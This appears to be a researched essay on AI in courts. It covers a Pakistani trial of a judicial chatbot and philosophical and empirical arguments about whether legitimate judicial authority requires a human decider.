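Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested whether AI could help. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes. They then randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 received the chatbot and six lectures on using it well, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

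Judges trained to use the chatbot sent it about 212 prompts each, while those who had taken only the general course sent about 25. Court records exist only for whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of trained judges. In a typical district, where about 20 percent of judges had the chatbot and the training, courts resolved 6.3 percent more cases, or about 1,850 more a year. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

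The gain may be smaller than this. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have decided about 30 percent more cases, which is a large effect for a research and drafting assistant. The court records also cover only one year after the training. The steady appeal rate is weak evidence of quality, because litigants appeal only when they notice a mistake and can afford to challenge it. It will take years to learn how many of the new judgments higher courts overturn.

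The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. It preferred the later one in about 59 percent of comparisons for the trained judges and 42 percent for those without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about as often as they agreed with each other. Their agreement makes it less likely that the model simply preferred prose written by a similar model, but a well-written judgment doesn't necessarily reach the right result.

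About a fifth of the prompts were requests for something close to a decision, such as the right outcome or the reasoning for an order, with little input from the judge. The court records can't show whether those cases went worse than the others. Because the chatbot logs such requests, a court that wanted the faster service without this risk could block or review them.

Delay and error can be weighed against each other, at least roughly. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and 45 of the decisions stay wrong. A tool lets it decide 1,063 cases, the gain in the Pakistani trial, but raises the share that stay wrong from 4.5 to 5.5 percent, or about 58 decisions. The court settles 63 cases that would otherwise have waited, but 13 more decisions stay wrong. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong decision does less than about five times as much harm as the wait, which may be true for an unpaid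 phone bill but hardly for an eviction or a prison sentence.

Strict limits on judges can let more of the lawyers' mistakes through. Lawyers and litigants who draft with AI can file more documents, and a judge barred from using AI to search or summarise them has less time for each. In the invented example, if lack of time cuts the judge's catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, the rate of lawyers' mistakes that go uncaught rises from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, even though the tools are no less accurate.

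## Does legitimate authority require a human decider?

Many people would object to AI judges even if the AI made fewer mistakes than human judges, and many governments seem to agree. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States have endorsed a right to have a person review important automated decisions and make the final call. Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. Anyone who defends the right on grounds of authority needs reasons that still apply when the AI decides better than the people it would replace.

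### A power given to one person

Lawyers have long held that someone given a power may not pass it on without permission. Before a judge takes office, a government or the voters look at her record. She swears an oath, and a disciplinary body can remove her. If she lets a program decide, the losing party is bound by something that has met none of these conditions. This would be wrong even if the program decided well, just as it would be wrong for her to hand the case to a cleverer brother who decided it well. Justice Sheehan reasoned in much this way in Québec when he annulled an arbitrator's award even though he agreed with its central legal conclusion.

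An obvious objection to requiring a human decider is that judges already depend heavily on clerks. The Canadian Judicial Council's ban on delegation covers clerks and programs alike, so it gives no special reason to distrust machines, and it doesn't settle how much help is too much. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) describes a series of AI assistants that shows why this line is hard to draw. One program writes the opinion after the judge has told it who should win, and a more advanced one also proposes the winner. A judge who picks the winner herself has clearly kept the decision, but if the program proposes the winner, she has kept it only if she would notice and reject a bad proposal.

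Courts could test whether judges would delegate their decisions to AI. They could give judges draft rulings in old cases with clear answers, reverse the outcome in some of the drafts, and count how many reversed drafts each judge accepts. A judge who accepts most of the reversed drafts is delegating the decision.

The ban on delegation also depends on who holds the power now, and a country can change that. Volokh thinks the US Constitution assumes human judges, partly because it requires them to take oaths and receive salaries. AI judges would therefore need an amendment, and he would want it to have broad support and to follow long experience with AI in lesser roles. After such an amendment, the program would hold the power itself, so nobody would be delegating. The ban explains why a judge may not hand over her cases on her own initiative, but it is not an argument against a country appointing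 a machine.

Citron and Calo (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, see a "crisis of legitimacy" in government agencies' use of automation. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise, so an agency that relies on a system its staff don't understand undermines the reason for its power. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, replies that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than the status quo does. These positions are compatible if the agency can explain, test and change its own system. Citron and Calo's criticism has more force for the many agencies that buy their systems from contractors.

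### Reasons and the mind behind them

The demand for reasons rests partly on the losing party's claim to a hearing. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that adjudication lets people take part in a decision in a special way, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. For the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, hearing those arguments is part of treating people with respect, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) recount in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. On this view, the law owes a tenant facing eviction a decider her argument could have persuaded, and a process that couldn't consider her argument would wrong her even if its ruling were correct.

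Volokh would judge an AI's reasoning by the opinions it writes. He proposes a blind contest in which an AI program and a group of ordinary judges write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, says which opinions it finds persuasive. The program needs only to match the average judge, since average judges are the ones it would replace. He chose persuasion as the standard because people disagree about which rulings are fair or correct, and experts persuaded by an opinion have in effect agreed that its result is right. Likewise, if the panel finds the program's rulings the most compassionate, it matters little to him whether the program feels anything.

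The way Volokh's program would choose a result is harder to accept. It would write the best opinion it could for each possible result and then adopt the result with the most persuasive opinion. Volokh admits that the opinion need not be a true account of how the program reached its result. He replies that human judges also react first and explain afterwards, and often can't say with confidence why they believed one witness over another.

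This matters on appeal, where the losing party attacks the judge's reasons. In Volokh's design, the strength of the opinion helps to select the result, so a lawyer who exposes a weak argument is attacking a cause of the ruling. If a program instead reached its result in some other way and then wrote an opinion to fit, the lawyer could defeat every argument in the opinion without challenging what produced the result. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base the parties' right to an explanation on their interest in contesting a decision, and an opinion written to fit the result would not serve that interest well.

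Suppose a judge dislikes a tenant's accent, rules for the landlord, and then writes faultless reasons. She has wronged the tenant even if the landlord deserved to win, so the quality of the reasons can't be all that matters. But the example may help the case for letting AI decide. A court can rerun a program with only the tenant's name changed and see whether the result differs, but it can't make the judge hear the case afresh from a tenant with a different accent.

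Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) raises a more basic objection in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*. He argues that even if a program accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, its answer would have the wrong source, because it would come from correlations between such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

An experiment on contracts suggests that a program can still respond to the relevant features of a case. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated clause in real contracts and asked people and language models to work out what it provided. When the researchers changed other terms, the models' answers moved in the direction the new wording implied. A system that changes its answer when relevant facts change, and keeps it when irrelevant ones do, does much of what people want from a judge. This doesn't show that the system understands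 the contract, but the parties may not need that understanding.

The argument from reasons, like Bennett Moses's comparison of judges with voters, is strongest where the judge has discretion. No argument can prove to a defendant facing five to fifteen years in prison that nine years is right and eight is wrong. He has to trust that somebody weighed his life against his crime, and well-written reasons can't replace that.

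### A judge who could be in the dock

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) objects that an AI judge could never stand where the defendant stands. A human judge or juror can think "there but for the grace of God go I". The paper argues that a verdict is a form of self-rule because citizens judge people whose place they could take. Its main example is the criminal jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. Lyria Bennett Moses makes a similar point, that a judge lives under the law she applies.

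In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that exchangeable roles make mercy possible. They hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. They also say that their reason for keeping some judgments human would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure.

One strength of their argument is that it explains why American states that kept women off juries wronged the women on trial, even when the verdicts were correct. But many human judges meet its standard only in theory. A well-paid federal judge with a job for life could be charged with selling drugs on a street corner, but she knows that she almost certainly never will be.

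Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision start from the record of judicial discretion, which he writes has had "dismaying and socially destructive effects". He examined several justifications for such a right and, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, found each inadequate. He would replace it with a right to a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A defendant may reasonably prefer a program to a judge who could in theory swap places with him but treats him worse than the program would.

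Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could accept all of this as a criticism of judges and still say that a better program would lack the right relationship to the defendant. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) opposes AI judges on other grounds, but he answers this objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* by arguing that exchangeable roles serve further ends, which AI judges might achieve by other means. For instance, if living under the law restrains a human judge, a program with no desire for power may not need that restraint, though the people who run it would.

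Mercy is harder to replace, but a human judge could still provide it without making the whole decision. A program might set the longest sentence the law supports, and a judge could then reduce it but never raise it. California's insurance law similarly lets software grant care but allows only a clinician to refuse it. The objection also has little force outside cases about people. Two construction companies arguing over a payment can't swap places with any judge, and neither is asking for mercy.

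### Self-government

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worried about a society governed by algorithms, which he called an algocracy. He built on David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Danaher argued that algorithms may govern better than people can, yet leave people with less chance to take part in public decisions or understand them. He considered resisting such systems, or adapting by making people better able to understand them, and thought neither was likely to work without giving up other things people value.

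The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that whether power is justified depends on what it is used for, how it is used, and whether the right person holds it. Good results can satisfy only the first condition. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), he argues that ordinary competent members of a community must be able to find out whether those in power are using it properly. Officials therefore owe explanations to the public as well as to the person a decision affects. A benefits office that can explain each refusal to the applicant, but can't tell voters how its system treats applicants in general, would fail this requirement.

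The best argument that legitimate authority doesn't require a human decider is that voters govern themselves mainly by choosing the people who make their laws. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democratic republic in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also give people advisory opinions in advance. Kieffaber thinks textualists, who believe judges should apply a statute's words as written, have to welcome this. A judge who bends a statute to her own taste takes power from the voters, and a machine that applied the statute faithfully would restore it.

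That works only where statutes settle the case. Legislators write words like "reasonable" because they can't foresee every dispute, and whoever decides what is reasonable completes the law. In Kieffaber's republic, some of that power would pass to the people who train the model. The legislature could reclaim part of it by choosing the model in public, publishing its test results, and voting on any important change. Lazar's requirement would then be easier to meet, although nobody could explain every ruling in terms of the model's internal workings.

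Danaher's worry about participation would remain. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) expect AI adjudication to make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating. A country where nobody serves on a jury or argues before a judge might apply its laws more accurately, but fewer of its citizens might know them.

Winter, a legal scholar, assesses AI judging against equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence, which he treats as pillars of liberal democracy. Of the three, independence may matter most for self-government. A government that wants to capture its courts has to replace judges one at a time, and the remaining judges can resist. If it controlled Judge.AI, it could change thousands of rulings with one update, however accurate the system had been before.

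### Raz and the case for an accurate AI

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favourable to AI. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate over a person if she would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following its instructions than by deciding for herself. For example, two neighbours who want to respect their boundary do better to accept a surveyor's line than to argue from memory. They also have to treat the line as settling the question, because if they weighed it as one more opinion, they would be back to arguing.

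Raz's test doesn't require the surveyor to be human. Courts sometimes have to supply a missing term when a contract doesn't cover an event. Arbel and Hoffman's models recovered the hidden clause 88 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for experienced lawyers and about half for lay people. On Raz's test, companies that want to honour the deal they really made would have a reason to follow the model. Arbel and Hoffman propose only that courts be allowed to weigh a model's prediction as evidence and that parties be allowed to name a model in the contract.

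Raz's test can also give a different answer for each person and subject, which suits AI because its accuracy varies. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. That was still better than any group of people managed, but a company that had bargained for an unusual term would have much less reason to let the model decide.

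Raz later added a condition that allows for the self-government argument. On some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Danaher and Raz could therefore agree about marriage and surveying but disagree about whether a community should decide its own legal disputes even if it decides them worse. That seems more plausible for disputes about abortion or the limits of free speech than for one about an unpaid phone bill.

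A machine might also fail to qualify as an authority at all. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) interprets Raz as holding that an authority must be able to communicate its instructions, and that people must be able to identify those instructions without reopening the question they were meant to settle. A chatbot can meet both conditions. Many legal theorists also think that law needs an author who intends to make it. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models have no intentions but can still produce legal texts, and that this is a reason to drop the requirement.

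In November 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance from his 49-word prompt, and that the council had passed it without knowing this. The case is limited as evidence about authority, because the 35-member council adopted the text and human votes gave it legal force. A judge likewise gives legal force to a program's draft when she reads and adopts it, provided that she really chose it.

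### What people accept as fair

Raz thought nobody can have legitimate political authority without the power to get people to follow it, so public acceptance matters even on his view. But acceptance alone can't create the right to decide. A town's belief that an impostor is its judge doesn't make his rulings lawful.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured acceptance in two online experiments. In September 2020, they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who was denied a refund for a camera, bail, or a light sentence for manslaughter. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

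| Change in the procedure | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | –0.47 | –0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Decision that people can follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the 2021 experiment, an algorithm that offered a hearing and an understandable decision scored about as well as a human who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting". The finding is useful for a court that now decides minor matters on paper and without explanation, but it doesn't show that an algorithm matches a judge who holds a hearing and explains her decision.

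The gap was about 0.56 points for the manslaughter sentence and 0.35 for the camera refund, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people would more readily accept machines in small claims.

The researchers also asked why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 percent, the feeling that the decider understood John for 12 percent, and the feeling that he had a voice for only 2 percent. These shares rest on assumptions that the data can't test, but they suggest that many people's discomfort comes from fear of error and might fade as the systems improve. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story described both deciders as highly accurate. But the survey question was whether the procedure was fair, and someone could answer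 yes and still deny that a machine has any right to send John to prison.

Newer experiments have tested ways to close the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2026), in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people about decisions on refugee placement, daycare and university admission. Participants again rated automated decisions as less fair, but reasons tailored to the individual raised the ratings.

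In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review makes algorithmic decisions seem as fair as human ones. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The reviewed decisions scored as well as the purely human ones, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. Human review completely closed the gap between algorithmic and human decisions among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

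The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check leads people to accept a flawed system. An insurer or court that cared only about public acceptance could get it by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. In the Cigna case, doctors allegedly signed refusals in about a second each, and the findings suggest their involvement would reassure many people who had not heard how they worked. Fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether a person is still making the decision.

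Other research suggests that people don't always see a judge who uses AI as equal to one who doesn't. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, cite an experiment by Fine and colleagues in which 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied on their own expertise. Measures of trust and of fair procedure may capture different things. Neither study asked people who had just lost their own case, whose acceptance a court most needs.

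### Advisers and advocates

An adviser can steer a decision without signing it, so some of the arguments apply to AI advice too.

| Argument | Decider | Adviser whose advice usually prevails | Advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power given to one person | Applies | Applies to the decider who defers | Does not apply |
| Reasons | Applies, most strongly where there is discretion | Applies if the decision's stated reasons leave out the advice | Does not apply, because the reader can test the argument |
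| Exchangeable roles | Applies mainly in criminal cases | Weak while a person remains free to show mercy | Does not apply |
| Self-government | Applies to public power | Applies if one system advises every court | Seldom applies, unless a few suppliers write most arguments |

It is uncertain how much AI advice influences judges. Reviews of American risk scores have found modest effects, but Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that advice shortened some sentences, while racial bias persisted. Ho, one of the researchers, suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from the AI's recommendation. This might reduce bias, but it would also make disagreeing with the program more work than following it. A fairer version would ask judges to pause before agreeing as well.

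*"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* compares an AI assistant to a career law clerk. A clerk who stays for decades may gain great influence over one judge, but a program can advise every judge in the country at once, indefinitely, so its advice could become national policy without any vote or appointment. Courts could reduce this risk by using several systems and letting the parties comment on the advice.

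Most of these arguments don't apply to advocates, because their work binds nobody. Volokh's rule of judging the output and ignoring the method suits a legal brief, since a judge can reject a bad one whoever wrote it. He then argues that a program able to write winning briefs would need little more to become a judge, just the ability to compare two opinions and pick the more persuasive one. That may be technically right, but the added step of choosing an opinion turns an argument into a binding order.

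Some advocates also hold power. A prosecutor argues before the judge but first decides whom to charge and what plea to offer, and a defendant who fears a long sentence may accept the offer without a trial. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's manslaughter story, the prosecutor drops a murder charge in return for a guilty plea, which shapes the defendant's punishment before a judge considers it. A prosecutor could use AI to draft her closing speech as freely as the defence does, but when she chooses the charge she is a decider, and the arguments about authority apply to her as they do to a judge.
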